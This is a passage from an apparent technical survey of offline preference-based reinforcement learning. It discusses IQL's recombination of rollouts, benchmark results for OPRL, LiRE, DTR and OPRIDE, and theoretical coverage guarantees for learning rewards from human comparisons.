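4. With β = 1, the policy ends up with the same action probabilities as CPL's policy for this problem, and so the same expected return of 9.8. A larger β brings it closer to 10.

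The rollout that contained a1 returned only 6, because b1 followed. IQL values a1 at 9.6 because it estimates V(B) from all the data for state B, regardless of rollout, which lets it recombine rollouts. The unrecorded action b3 doesn't appear in any of the losses, so IQL never estimates its value.

Here τ = 0.5 would also have picked a1, but it fails in other cases. Suppose a1 gives 6 and ends the episode, and the data contain three rollouts: a1 alone, a2 then b1, and a2 then b2. At τ = 0.5, V(B) is 3, so a2 is worth 5 and the policy takes a1. At τ = 0.9, a2 is worth 6.6, so the policy takes a2 and then b2, for a return of 7. Kostrikov and colleagues found the same effect in a small maze, using one optimal rollout and 99 random ones. A method that estimated the value of the average recorded behaviour lost the reward signal a short distance from the goal, while IQL's values were close to optimal.

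Lucky outcomes also distort IQL less than they distort a top-fraction clone. The lopsided loss applies only to the choice of action, and the ordinary squared error in L_Q averages over what happens next. In the earlier gambling example, the safe action is worth 6 and the gamble is worth 3, so IQL favours the safe action even though all the highest returns came from gambles.

### What recombination achieves with true rewards

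In 2021, Kostrikov and colleagues tested IQL with the true rewards, so their results show what recombination can do without the errors that a learned reward adds. The clearest case is AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal. In the medium and large mazes, few or no recordings are close to optimal, and IQL has to combine parts of several to find a route.

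| Dataset | Clone of all data | Top-10% clone | One-step method | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 54.6 | 62.8 | 64.3 | 74.0 | 87.5 |
| Small maze, diverse | 45.6 | 50.2 | 60.7 | 84.0 | 62.2 |
| Medium maze, play | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Medium maze, diverse | 0.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
| Large maze, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| Large maze, diverse | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 47.5 |
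| Total | 100.2 | 134.2 | 125.3 | 303.6 | 378.0 |

IQL's total is nearly three times that of the top-10% clone, and almost all of the clone's score comes from the small maze. However, if fewer than a tenth of the rollouts reached the goal, the top 10% included failures, and a tighter filter might have done better.

The one-step method is a more informative control. It estimates the value of the recorded behaviour and improves on it once, much as IQL would with τ = 0.5. It scored close to zero in the larger mazes. Kostrikov and colleagues also varied τ within IQL and found that AntMaze scores rose as τ increased. Varying τ changes only how values pass backwards, so this is good evidence that recombination caused the improvement.

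The paper's abstract claims that IQL can "improve substantially over the best behavior in the data". The AntMaze results make this plausible, but the paper doesn't give the best rollout's return for any dataset. IQL also left plenty of room for improvement, since its AntMaze total rose from 370.1 to 473.7 out of a possible 600 after a million steps of training in the environment.

On the running tasks, where the datasets contain many good rollouts, recombination mattered much less. Over nine datasets, IQL averaged 76.9, CQL 77.6 and the top-10% clone 74.0.

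These figures also correct the Decision Transformer comparison in the section on cloning. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues took CQL's scores from an older version of the environments, which generally gives lower scores. On the six running datasets that appear in both papers, CQL averaged 50.5 in the old comparison and 65.5 in the new one, while the top-10% clone averaged 61.6 and 58.9. So the clone's lead over CQL on these tasks came from using CQL scores from the older version.

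### Replacing the true reward with a learned one

A learned reward can lead IQL to a worse policy even if every label is right. Preference pairs usually contain segments of equal length, so adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the Bradley–Terry probabilities. This is harmless if all episodes last equally long. But in the example where a1 ends the episode, subtracting 2 from every reward changes the returns from 6 and 7 to 4 and 3, which gives the shorter, worse option the higher return.

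*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* was an early test of the whole pipeline. Its method, OPRL, trains several reward models on the same labels and uses their disagreement to choose which pair of segments a person compares next. If a fraction p of the models predict that the person will prefer the first segment, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is zero when the models all agree and highest when they are evenly split. OPRL collects a label for the pair with the highest disagreement, retrains the models and repeats.

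The main experiments used five D4RL tasks on which a constant reward gave clearly worse results than the true reward. The labels were computed from the true reward. In the table, 100 is the result of the same offline method with the true reward, and 0 is the result of a random policy.

| Task | Random questions | Questions chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze, rolling ball | 78.2 | 93.5 |
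| Medium maze, rolling ball | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 |

OPRL needed only about 10 labelled pairs for the small maze, 15 for the medium maze and 200 for HalfCheetah. In a pilot study, six people supplied the labels for the medium maze. The best score was 122.6, compared with 134.6 using the true reward.

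On most of these tasks, policies trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The experiments don't include behaviour cloning on only the best fraction of the data, but the zero-reward runs come close to cloning all of it, because OPRL's policy learner, advantage-weighted regression, becomes behaviour cloning when every reward is zero. On the medium maze, this clone scored 34.5, so most of the policy's performance came from the preference labels.

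The paper doesn't report the best rollout's return either, but one experiment allows a rough check. The researchers recorded 1,000 random rollouts of a cart with a pole attached, each 200 steps long. They then used OPRL to train the cart to balance the pole, spin it clockwise or spin it counter-clockwise, and counted the steps on which it did so.

| Behaviour | Average in the data (standard error) | OPRL's average |
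|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23.07 (0.37) | 111.35 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71.39 (2.01) | 128.20 |
| Spinning counter-clockwise | 72.12 (2.06) | 190.37 |

If the standard errors come from the 1,000 rollouts, multiplying them by √1,000 gives the standard deviation across rollouts. For clockwise spinning, this is about 64 steps, so OPRL was less than one standard deviation above the average, and many random rollouts probably did better. For balancing, it is about 12 steps, so OPRL was more than seven standard deviations above the average. Few, if any, of the recordings can have balanced the pole that long. This is some of the better evidence that an offline preference learner can exceed the best behaviour in its data, although the data were random and the task was simple.

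### Getting more from each label

OPRL's mostly good results don't carry over to harder manipulation tasks. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built MetaWorld datasets from the attempts online learners made in training, up to the point where they succeeded about half the time. P-IQL (called MR in the paper) and the proposed method, LiRE, received the same number of labels, which a script computed from the true reward. The table gives success rates in percent with 1,000 labels.

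| Task | Online learner when recording stopped | IQL, true reward | P-IQL | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 47.0 | 88.3 | 9.3 | 83.1 |
| Button press behind a wall | 36.0 | 56.3 | 0.6 | 81.5 |
| Box close | 46.0 | 93.4 | 17.1 | 89.1 |
| Dial turn | 49.3 | 75.4 | 59.1 | 76.9 |
| Sweep | 32.0 | 98.3 | 90.8 | 75.9 |
| Sweep into | 55.3 | 78.8 | 26.1 | 57.7 |
| Drawer open | 61.3 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 99.7 |
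| Lever pull | 78.0 | 98.5 | 50.9 | 99.5 |
| Average | 50.6 | 86.1 | 43.8 | 82.9 |

With the true reward, IQL did much better than the learner that produced its data. P-IQL lost all of that gain on average and did worse than the learner on five of the eight tasks. On the first button task, it did no better than IQL with every reward set to zero, which succeeded 12.1% of the time. With 500 labels, choosing questions by disagreement, as OPRL does, raised the average from 40.4 to 42.5, but it made no real difference with 1,000.

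LiRE changes both the questions and the formula. It builds a ranked list of segments instead of comparing unrelated pairs. It places each new segment by comparing it with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the better or worse half, and so on. With 100 labels, it ranks about 47 segments, which yield over 1,000 pairs for training. Because the list ranks each segment against many others, it also contains some information about how much better one segment is than another.

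LiRE also replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with S₁/(S₁ + S₂), where S₁ and S₂ are the two segments' predicted total rewards and are always positive. This exaggerates differences between good segments. If Bradley–Terry gave three segments scores of 1, 2 and 3, the new formula would give them scores proportional to e¹, e² and e³, or roughly 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1.

Choi and colleagues tested the two changes separately with 500 labels. P-IQL averaged 40.4, the lists alone raised this to 45.9, the new formula alone to 53.7, and both together to 74.8. But P-IQL scored low partly because its reward model was trained too little. Training the model for 5,000 passes over the same labels instead of 300 raised P-IQL's average to 56.7. With the same longer training and the usual formula, the lists reached 74.6, so training time alone does not explain their advantage.

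The new formula changes the goal as well as the accuracy of the reward. It stretches the top of the scale, making one excellent step worth more than several fairly good ones, so a different policy can become optimal. This probably suits tasks in which the robot either succeeds or fails. It may also explain how LiRE beat the true reward on the button behind a wall (81.5 to 56.3), since the true reward is not the same as success.

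Choi and colleagues don't report results for a policy cloned from the top fraction of the data, or for the best rollout. The best rollouts presumably succeeded, and no policy can do better than that when the measure is success rate. However, LiRE did better on all eight tasks than the online learner at the end of recording, and that final learner was probably close to the best policy that contributed to the data. This is a stricter test than beating the dataset's average, which includes the learner's early attempts.

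LiRE was less successful on three datasets that mixed noisy expert rollouts with random behaviour and other tasks. It averaged 47.4 with 1,000 labels, while IQL averaged 71.8 with the true reward. But with 200 real labels from one of the researchers, LiRE succeeded at a button task 90.7% of the time, compared with 38.0% for P-IQL. Each of LiRE's questions depends on the last answer, so the labelling is hard to divide among many people.

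*TROFI* (2025) also learns a reward from ranked rollouts, as T-REX does, but then trains a policy offline, without practice. Training offline removes much of the benefit of a reward that extrapolates. Suppose again that a robot has been recorded running at up to 3 metres per second. If the reward equals speed, a robot that can practise can learn to go faster. An offline learner such as IQL can only reuse recorded actions, so it can beat 3 metres per second only by joining good strides from different runs.

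The paper calls its findings initial. On some tasks, ranking a small number of rollouts worked better than ranking the full dataset, and the paper has no explanation. It suggests that how easy a reward is to learn from may matter as well as how accurate it is. If so, a high score is only indirect evidence that the reward model captured the ranking.

### How reward errors create bad joins

Value learning makes reward errors worse in two ways. Errors add up over many steps, which is why the D-REX condition divides the reward's error by 1 − γ. The learner also favours continuations with the highest estimated values, so it tends to select overestimates. Suppose ten continuations are equally good, but each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average. Raising τ helps IQL find good joins, but also makes it more sensitive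 to these overestimates.

Tu and colleagues give an example in which such errors make a policy worse than its data. Each episode starts in state 1 or 2, passes through 3 or 4, and ends in 5 or 6. The reward model is trained on comparisons of the four recorded routes.

| Route | In the data? | True return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 → 5 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 1 → 4 → 6 | yes | 2 | 3 |
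| 2 → 4 → 5 | yes | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2 → 4 → 6 | yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 → 4 → 5 | no | 3 | 4.5 |

From state 1, a value-learning method chooses the last route because that route has the highest estimated return. The method gets a return of 3, while cloning the best recorded route from that state would get 4.

The reward model puts all four recorded routes in the right order, so checking it against the labels would not reveal the problem. Its errors partly cancel in the recordings. It underestimates the step from 2 to 4 by 0.5 and overestimates the step from 4 to 5 by 1, so its total for the route through both is only 0.5 too high. The new route replaces the first of these steps with the one from 1 to 4, which the model overestimates by 0.5, so the errors add up to 1.5. Labels on segments constrain the total reward of each segment, but errors that cancel within a segment may no longer cancel when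 its steps are combined with steps from other segments.

### Staying close to recorded rollouts

Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, tries to prevent bad joins by combining Decision Transformer with value learning. Decision Transformer mostly reproduces recorded rollouts and is poor at joining them. This is normally a weakness, but it is also a safeguard if the rewards are unreliable. DTR's policy loss is

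L_π = L_DT − λ · ΣQ(s, â),

where L_DT penalises departures from the recorded actions, â is the action the policy proposes, and the sum runs over the steps of a recorded stretch. The weight λ starts at zero and grows during training. At first the policy only learns to imitate rollouts according to their estimated return, and later it has more freedom to choose actions with high Q. When it acts, DTR enters five target returns, from half to twice the highest estimated return in the data, and takes whichever suggested action has the highest Q.

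DTR also trains several reward models, rescales each model's output, and then averages the rescaled outputs. Tu and colleagues found that the raw rewards hardly differed from step to step. Rescaling the average instead would have magnified its errors along with the useful differences.

They tested DTR on nine D4RL running datasets with crowdsourced human labels, and used up to 2,000 preference pairs when they varied the label budget. They plot a comparison with the true reward but don't report results for a policy cloned from the top fraction of the data or for the best rollout. The table therefore adds Kostrikov and colleagues' results on the same nine datasets.

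| Method | Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | human preferences | 67.5 |
| P-IQL | human preferences | 73.3 |
| Top-10% clone | true returns | 74.0 |
| IQL | true rewards | 76.9 |
| Decision Transformer with value learning | human preferences | 78.3 |
| DTR | human preferences | 82.9 |

P-IQL did about as well as the top-10% clone, although it had no access to the true returns. DTR did better than both overall, but its advantage came from the six datasets with less expert behaviour. On the three medium-expert datasets, DTR averaged 103.7 and the clone 104.3. The scores come from two papers, so small differences may reflect test conditions. Many of these tasks also give good results with the wrong reward, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the methods learned people's preferences.

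It isn't clear that DTR's gain came from avoiding bad joins, because the experiments didn't measure how often the other methods made them. Decision Transformer, which joins rollouts least, had the lowest score in the table, and adding value learning to it raised the average by almost 11 points, so recombination was useful on these tasks even with a learned reward. Using a constant weight instead of a growing one lowered DTR's score from 82.9 to 79.6, and removing the rescaling lowered it to 80.3. These effects are modest, but they support having the policy imitate first and recombine later.

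DTR's score comes from the policy at the end of training, unlike many of the results in earlier sections, which come from the best policy found during training. Using the best policy would have raised DTR's score to 85.1.

### Pessimism about uncertain values

Another safeguard is to trust a value less when several models disagree about it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, use disagreement both to choose questions and to train the policy. They argue that OPRL may spend questions on rewards that have nothing to do with good behaviour. OPRIDE therefore trains several value functions and looks for two rollouts, x and y, that maximise

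|(V₁(x) − V₂(x)) − (V₁(y) − V₂(y))|,

where V₁ and V₂ are two of the value functions. Suppose V₁ gives x and y values of 10 and 6. If V₂ gives them 5 and 1, both agree that x is better by 4, the expression is zero, and there is little to learn from asking. If V₂ gives them 5 and 9, the two disagree about which rollout is better, and the expression is 8.

When training the policy, OPRIDE lowers the discount factor γ on the steps where the estimates of Q vary most. A lower γ reduces how much the later value counts towards the value of that step. In Tu and colleagues' example, the step from 1 to 4 has an estimated reward of 1.5 and leads to an estimated value of 3. If γ falls from 1 to 0.7 on that step, the bad route is worth 1.5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6 instead of 4.5. The recorded route is worth 4, so the learner now correctly prefers it.

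The same caution can block a real improvement. In the earlier example where a1 gives 6 and ends the episode, a2 followed by b2 returns 7. If γ falls to 0.7 on the step that takes a2, IQL values a2 at 2 + 0.7 × 4.6 = 5.2 and chooses a1, for a return of 6. Return regularisation involves a similar compromise, because a policy that stays close to whole rollouts avoids good joins as well as bad ones. The recordings don't include the outcomes of untried joins, so they can't be used to determine how cautious to be. A theoretical version of pessimism evaluates the policy under the least favourable of all the reward models that fit the labels about equally well. In Tu and colleagues' example, the true rewards also fit the order of the labels, so this method would rule out the bad route.

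Yang, Hu and colleagues report strong results on MetaWorld with as few as ten questions, and report that their method outperforms earlier preference learners while using fewer questions. This is evidence that choosing questions carefully reduces the number of labels needed, but outperforming other preference learners doesn't establish that a policy outperformed its data. On LiRE's tasks, for instance, a method could do far better than P-IQL and still be worse than the policy that produced the recordings.

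In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang and colleagues change the order of the stages. Their method first learns from recordings without rewards or labels, using successor measures, which describe how often a policy will visit each state in the future. The policy's value under any reward is then the sum of the rewards weighted by these visits. In the toy problem, the policy that takes a1 and then b2 uses each action once, so its value is the reward for a1 plus the reward for b2. The preference pairs then guide a search over the learned representations and some fine-tuning.

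This means the labels only have to teach the system which behaviour people want, not how behaviour unfolds. The paper reports that its method needs fewer preferences than other offline methods to perform well. But errors in the learned reward could still make a bad combination look good, so learning the dynamics first doesn't by itself solve this problem.

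## What the data must cover

How much harm a flawed reward model can do depends on which behaviour the data contain and which comparisons people made. Theorists have turned this into guarantees, most of which have the same form. For any comparison policy π, with high probability,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ (how poorly the data cover π) × (an error that shrinks as labels accumulate),

where π̂ is the learned policy and J is the expected return under the true reward. Nobody needs to have recorded π itself. In the toy problem, the policy that takes a1 and then b2 returns 10. If the right side is 2 for that policy, the learned policy returns at least 8, which beats the best rollout's 7. If the right side is 4, the guarantee is only 6, and the learned policy may fall short of the best rollout. So a guarantee of this kind can establish that a policy exceeds its data, but only if some well-covered policy beats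 the best rollout by more than the error.

### An action that nobody compared

Hejna and colleagues give a very small example of missing coverage in an appendix to the CPL paper. There is one state with three actions, and people have only compared a1 with a2. If c1 labels favour a1 and c2 favour a2, the CPL loss is lowest whenever

α(log π(a1) − log π(a2)) = log(c1/c2).

Suppose the labels are evenly split. The policy then has to make a1 and a2 equally likely, but this condition doesn't involve a3. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) satisfy it, and so do (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). However many more comparisons of a1 with a2 we collect, both policies will have the same loss, although one never takes the unseen action a3 and the other takes it 80% of the time.

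Larger problems have the same gap, because there are usually far more state-action pairs than comparisons, and each comparison constrains only one combination of log-probabilities. Fitting a reward model instead doesn't help, because the labels don't constrain the reward for a3.

A pessimistic learner picks the policy with the better worst case. Suppose we know that no two actions differ in reward by more than 10, and we measure every reward relative to a1. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) is then worth 0 under every reward function that fits the labels, while the policy (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) could be worth anything from −8 to +8. The learner therefore picks the first policy, which avoids a3. If a3 is actually the best action, that policy earns up to 8 points less than the other.

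CPL's λ term has a similar effect without calculating any worst case. With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the policy that avoids a3 has a loss of 0.88, compared with 1.43 for the other policy.

### Measuring coverage

The most common coverage coefficient extends C\*, the ratio from the section on cloning, from the optimal policy to any policy π:

C(π) = the largest value, over all steps and state-action pairs, of P(π visits the pair) / P(the behaviour policy visits the pair).

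In the toy problem, half the rollouts contain a1 and half contain b2. The policy that takes a1 and then b2 takes both actions every time, so C = 1/0.5 = 2. For the policy that takes a1 and then b3, C is infinite because the data never contain b3. Error bounds typically grow with √C, so a policy with C = 8 needs four times as much data as one with C = 2 for the same guarantee.

This coefficient counts visits, but preference learning also needs informative comparisons. A million recordings of a3 provide no information about its reward if nobody compares it with anything. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses a measure of coverage that accounts for this.

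They start with problems that last one step, such as choosing an answer to a prompt. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, that the features and weights are bounded, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Let φ(s, a) be the list of features. The comparisons enter through a matrix Σ, the average over all labelled pairs of xxᵀ, where x is the difference between the features of the two actions. The coverage of a policy is then

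√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), where u = (the policy's average features) − v.

The reference vector v can be any fixed feature vector. Comparisons only reveal differences in reward, so it makes sense to measure a policy against a vector that is common in the data, and Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common one. When Σ has no inverse, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it.

In the three-action example, we can give each action its own feature and use a1 as the reference. The coverage term for always taking a3 depends on who compared what:

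| Comparisons in the data | Coverage term for a3 |
|---|---|
| half a1 with a2, half a1 with a3 | 1.4 |
| half a1 with a2, half a2 with a3 | 2 |
| 99% a1 with a2, 1% a1 with a3 | 10 |
| all a1 with a2 | infinite |

The second row shows that a chain of comparisons through a2 can replace a direct comparison of a3 with a1. The third row shows that rare comparisons increase the number of labels needed. A coverage term of 10 instead of 1 requires 100 times as many labels for the same guarantee.

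Features can also extend coverage beyond the recorded actions. Suppose an action is a running speed and the reward is proportional to speed. People have compared 1 metre per second with 2, and 2 with 3. With 2 as the reference, the coverage term is 1 for running at 3 metres per second and 4 for running at 6, a speed nobody recorded. The guarantee for 6 is weaker but finite, so the theory allows extrapolation, but only because it assumes that the reward keeps rising in a straight line. The feeding robot that pushed the spoon past the mouth shows what can go wrong when a trend stops at a point the data don't reveal.

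### Why pessimism helps

Zhu and colleagues' algorithm has three steps.

1. Fit the reward weights to the labels by maximum likelihood, as an ordinary reward model does.
2. Collect all the weights that are close enough to the fitted ones, where differences count for more in directions that people compared often. With high probability, this confidence set contains the true weights.
3. Choose the policy whose expected reward, relative to v, is highest under the least favourable weights in the set.

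This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from each policy's estimated reward, in proportion to its coverage term. Zhu and colleagues prove that, leaving out the small correction to Σ, the learned policy's shortfall against the optimal policy is at most

c · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (g²n)) · √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u),

where n is the number of comparisons, δ is the probability that the bound fails, c is a constant, and u now belongs to the optimal policy. The number g gets smaller as the possible rewards get larger. The same bound holds with any other reference policy in place of the optimal one, which is what makes it relevant when the data don't cover the optimum.

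The proof works because the penalty stops the learner from choosing a poorly covered policy just because its reward was overestimated. If the learner chooses another policy over π, that policy must score at least as high as π even after the penalty. The learner can therefore do worse than π only by as much as the uncertainty about π, however wrong the reward model is about everything else.

Good coverage of the optimal policy is not enough without pessimism. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions and prove that the policy maximising the fitted reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above 1. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

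In an invented example with three actions, the true rewards are 1 for a1 and 0 for a2 and a3. People compare a1 with a2 thousands of times, but compare a1 with a3 only once. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a3 has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives a3 the highest reward in the allowed range, and the policy chooses a3. The expected shortfall relative to always choosing a1 is therefore 0.27, and more comparisons of a1 with a2 will never reduce it. A pessimistic learner subtracts a large penalty from a3's score because only one label supports it.

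Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with enough features and data, no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about Λ√(d/n) across all problems where the coverage term is at most Λ. Poor coverage therefore increases the worst-case shortfall for every method.

Their analysis also suggests that a person should next compare the pair whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover worst. OPRL's disagreement rule serves a similar purpose with neural networks. Zhu and colleagues say their own algorithm may not be directly usable with such networks, and they see methods such as CQL and IQL, and penalties that keep a policy near its starting point, as rough substitutes.

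### Single steps and whole rollouts

Recombination requires the data to contain each step of a rollout but not the whole rollout. If a dataset already contained the rollout a1, b2, there would be nothing to recombine.

The difference between the two kinds of coverage grows with the length of the task. Suppose each step offers two actions and the behaviour policy chooses each with equal probability. For any fixed sequence of actions, the single-step coefficient is 2, however long the task is. The coefficient for whole rollouts is the inverse of the probability of producing the entire sequence, so it is 4 after two steps and about a million after 20. A guarantee based on single-step coverage can therefore apply to a sequence that the data almost certainly don't contain, while one based on rollout coverage is useful mainly for behaviour that already appears fairly often in the data.

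Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study labels on whole rollouts. Their algorithm, like Zhu and colleagues', fits a reward by maximum likelihood and then plans for the least favourable reward in a confidence set around it. It doesn't need linear features, and the reward may depend on the whole rollout instead of being a sum over steps. They prove that the number of samples needed to compete with any policy the data covers grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They measure how well the data covers the comparison policy alone, using a new coefficient that is never larger than the one for whole rollouts.

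Zhan and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that learning from preferences needs this kind of coverage, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward for every step. The toy problem shows where such a difference can come from. Take the original two rollouts, a1, b1 and a2, b2, and consider two sets of rewards:

| | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | Return of a1, b1 | Return of a2, b2 | Best combination |
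|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | a1, b2 (10) |
| World 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 8 | a2, b1 (10) |

The second rollout is better by 1 in both worlds, so whole-rollout labels have the same probabilities in each. No learner can use these labels to tell which combination is best, and a policy that takes a1 and then b2 would return only 5 in World 2. Yet the single-step coefficient is 2 for both combinations. A learner given the individual rewards would find the best combination immediately.

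Zhu and colleagues' measure detects this problem when we apply it to rollouts by summing the features over all steps. With one feature per action, every comparison in the original data changes both actions at once, so the coverage term for a1, b2 is infinite. Adding the worse rollout a2, b1 and comparing all three pairs equally often lowers the term to 1.4. This is why three whole-rollout labels were enough in the first section. A poor rollout can be worth keeping because it may be the only one that lets a comparison isolate a single decision.

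### When whole-rollout labels are enough

Ren and Xie's guarantee for whole-rollout preferences, mentioned in the first section, needs only single-step coverage, but it requires two further assumptions. The true return must be a sum of step rewards, each between 0 and 1 in their analysis. All the rollouts must also be drawn independently from one behaviour policy that chooses each action from the current state alone.

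These assumptions matter because reward errors can cancel within the recorded rollouts, as they partly did in Tu and colleagues' example. Suppose a reward model is wrong by +1 on a1, −1 on a2, −1 on b1 and +1 on b2. The errors add up to zero in both original rollouts, a1 with b1 and a2 with b2, so they can't be detected from the labels. But they add up to +2 on a1 with b2. A behaviour policy that chose independently in A and B would produce all four combinations equally often. Comparing rollouts would then reveal the error, because it would be +2 on a1 with b2, −2 on a2 with b1 and 0 on the other two.

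Ren and Xie use a lemma that makes this general. If G is the reward model's total error on a rollout, then

(average of G under π)² ≤ H · C(π) · (average of G² in the data),

where H is the number of steps. In the example with four combinations, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. With only the original two rollouts, the right side would be 0 and the inequality would fail. Preferences can't detect an error that is the same on every rollout, so the proof uses a version of the lemma that ignores constant errors.

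Their algorithm is an actor-critic method, which means that it alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. It starts with a policy that chooses all actions equally often. In each round, it evaluates the current policy by choosing a reward function r and a value function f that together minimise

(the policy's estimated advantage over the recorded actions) + β · (inconsistency between f and r) + β · (preference loss of r).

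The preference loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The inconsistency term penalises differences between the value of each recorded step and its reward plus the value of what follows. The first term makes the method pessimistic because it favours the explanation of the data that makes the current policy look worst. In the toy problem, no recorded step contains b3, so f can assign b3 a low value and still fit the recordings and the labels.

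The algorithm then improves the policy by multiplying each action's probability by exp(f(s, a)/η), where η controls the size of the change, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Actions with low values, such as b3, become less likely. After K rounds, the final policy picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

Ren and Xie's Theorem 3 bounds the shortfall of this policy. With enough rounds, and leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the bound is

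√(1 + 1/α) · H² · √(C(π\*)/n),

where π\* is the best policy in the class that the algorithm considers and n is the number of labelled pairs. The proof works for any other comparison policy too. Since C counts single steps, this is a guarantee about recombination from whole-rollout labels. It allows the learned policy to approach a combination of actions that no rollout contains.

The factor with α is the price of using preferences. Let k be the sharpness of the judge's choices, so that a rollout that is better by D wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−kD)). Then

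α = (k²/2) · exp(kH) / (1 + exp(kH))².

Ren and Xie treat α as a constant, but for a fixed k it shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer. With k = 1, the factor √(1 + 1/α) is about 4.5 for 2 steps, 210 for 10 steps and 31,000 for 20 steps. A less reliable judge can give a better bound. With k = 0.1, the factor for 20 steps is only 44. A judge who almost always picks the better rollout gives nearly the same labels whether it is better by 10 or by 20, so the labels contain little information about the size of the difference. The problem may be smaller with real data, because the formula assumes the largest possible difference in return, which the recordings may rarely contain.

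### How much whole-rollout labels cost

Ren and Xie don't prove a lower bound for preferences, so the large factor may be a weakness of the proof. They do prove one for a related setting, in which each rollout comes with a noisy but unbiased estimate of its return. Their hard case is a chain of H steps with two actions each, one slightly better than the other, and a behaviour policy that picks between them at random. Any method can fall short by as much as a constant times H²/√n, even though C is at most 2 and the environment has no randomness to learn about.

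To guarantee a shortfall of at most ε in a task with H steps, a learner may need on the order of H⁴/ε² rollouts. The lower bound when every step has its own reward is H³/ε². Ren and Xie's upper bound for numerical labels matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so replacing step rewards with one total multiplies the number of rollouts needed by H, which is 64 in a 64-step task.

A learner may need far more data if the return isn't a sum. Suppose a rollout is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie prove that the number of rollouts any learner needs may then grow as 2 to the power H, even though C is still at most 2. For 20 steps, a learner needs at least 262,144 rollouts under their formula to bring the worst-case expected shortfall down to 1/8. It needs so many because almost every recorded rollout fails, and a failure doesn't reveal which step went wrong.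 The theorem concerns outcome labels, but comparing two failures would be no more helpful if the judge considers only success. A judge who can see which failure came closer to success provides information that these labels lack.

Some outcomes between these extremes are learnable. Ren and Xie define one coefficient that compares errors in the step rewards with the errors they cause in the outcome, and another that does the same for value estimates. If both are moderate, and the outcome has a structure that allows values to be computed backwards step by step, the number of rollouts needed stays polynomial.

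### The gap between the theorems and real data

None of these theorems compares the learned policy with the best rollout in the data. They may not guarantee that the policy matches that rollout, because the best behaviour in a dataset is often rare. If the behaviour policy produces a rollout once in 2,500 attempts, and the steps in that rollout hardly ever occur elsewhere, the coverage coefficient for copying it is about 2,500. The error bound is then √2,500 = 50 times larger than for a policy with perfect coverage. The guarantees are strongest when a good policy can be built from steps that are common in the data.

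The assumption of a single behaviour policy also excludes many real datasets. For example, D4RL's medium-replay and medium-expert datasets mix policies of different skill. An early action in a rollout from such a dataset can reveal which policy was acting, and therefore which actions will follow, as a1 does for b1 in the toy problem. Ren and Xie's theorem doesn't apply directly to these mixtures, although learning from them may still work.

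The theorems also assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the correct quantity, usually total reward. If people judge by regret, or prefer smooth movements that the reward ignores, the confidence set may exclude the true reward, and planning for the worst case in the set then no longer protects the learner. More labels make this worse in one respect, because the set shrinks around the wrong reward.

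Ren and Xie assume that the learner's function classes contain the true reward and, at least approximately, the right values. They also assume completeness, which means that a one-step update to any candidate value function gives a function the class can still represent closely. Completeness is a strong assumption about neural networks, but theorists can't simply drop it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (2024) argues that coverage and a class containing the right values aren't enough in general to evaluate even one fixed policy efficiently.

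Coverage is hard to measure. In a one-step problem with known features, a user can calculate Zhu and colleagues' coverage term for a given policy without knowing the reward. In a task with many steps, C depends on which states a policy would visit, and offline learners can't run the policy to find out. Continuous states hardly ever repeat, so estimating the ratio requires another model. Researchers rarely report such coefficients for real data, and the condition for D-REX is just as hard to check. Ren and Xie's choice of β also depends on the comparison policy's coverage, which a user won't know.

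Even with good coverage, the bounds are too loose to certify policies trained on today's datasets. The sparse MetaWorld condition had 10,000 labels on 64-step segments. For a 64-step task with that many labels and C = 2, H²√(C/n) is about 58 before multiplying by the factor for preferences, and the highest possible return is 64.

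## Benchmark flaws and necessary controls

Theory can't yet be used to prove that a particular trained policy outperforms its data, so claims that one does depend on benchmark scores. A high score is evidence of learning from preferences only if the same method does worse without them, and on several popular datasets it does no worse.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

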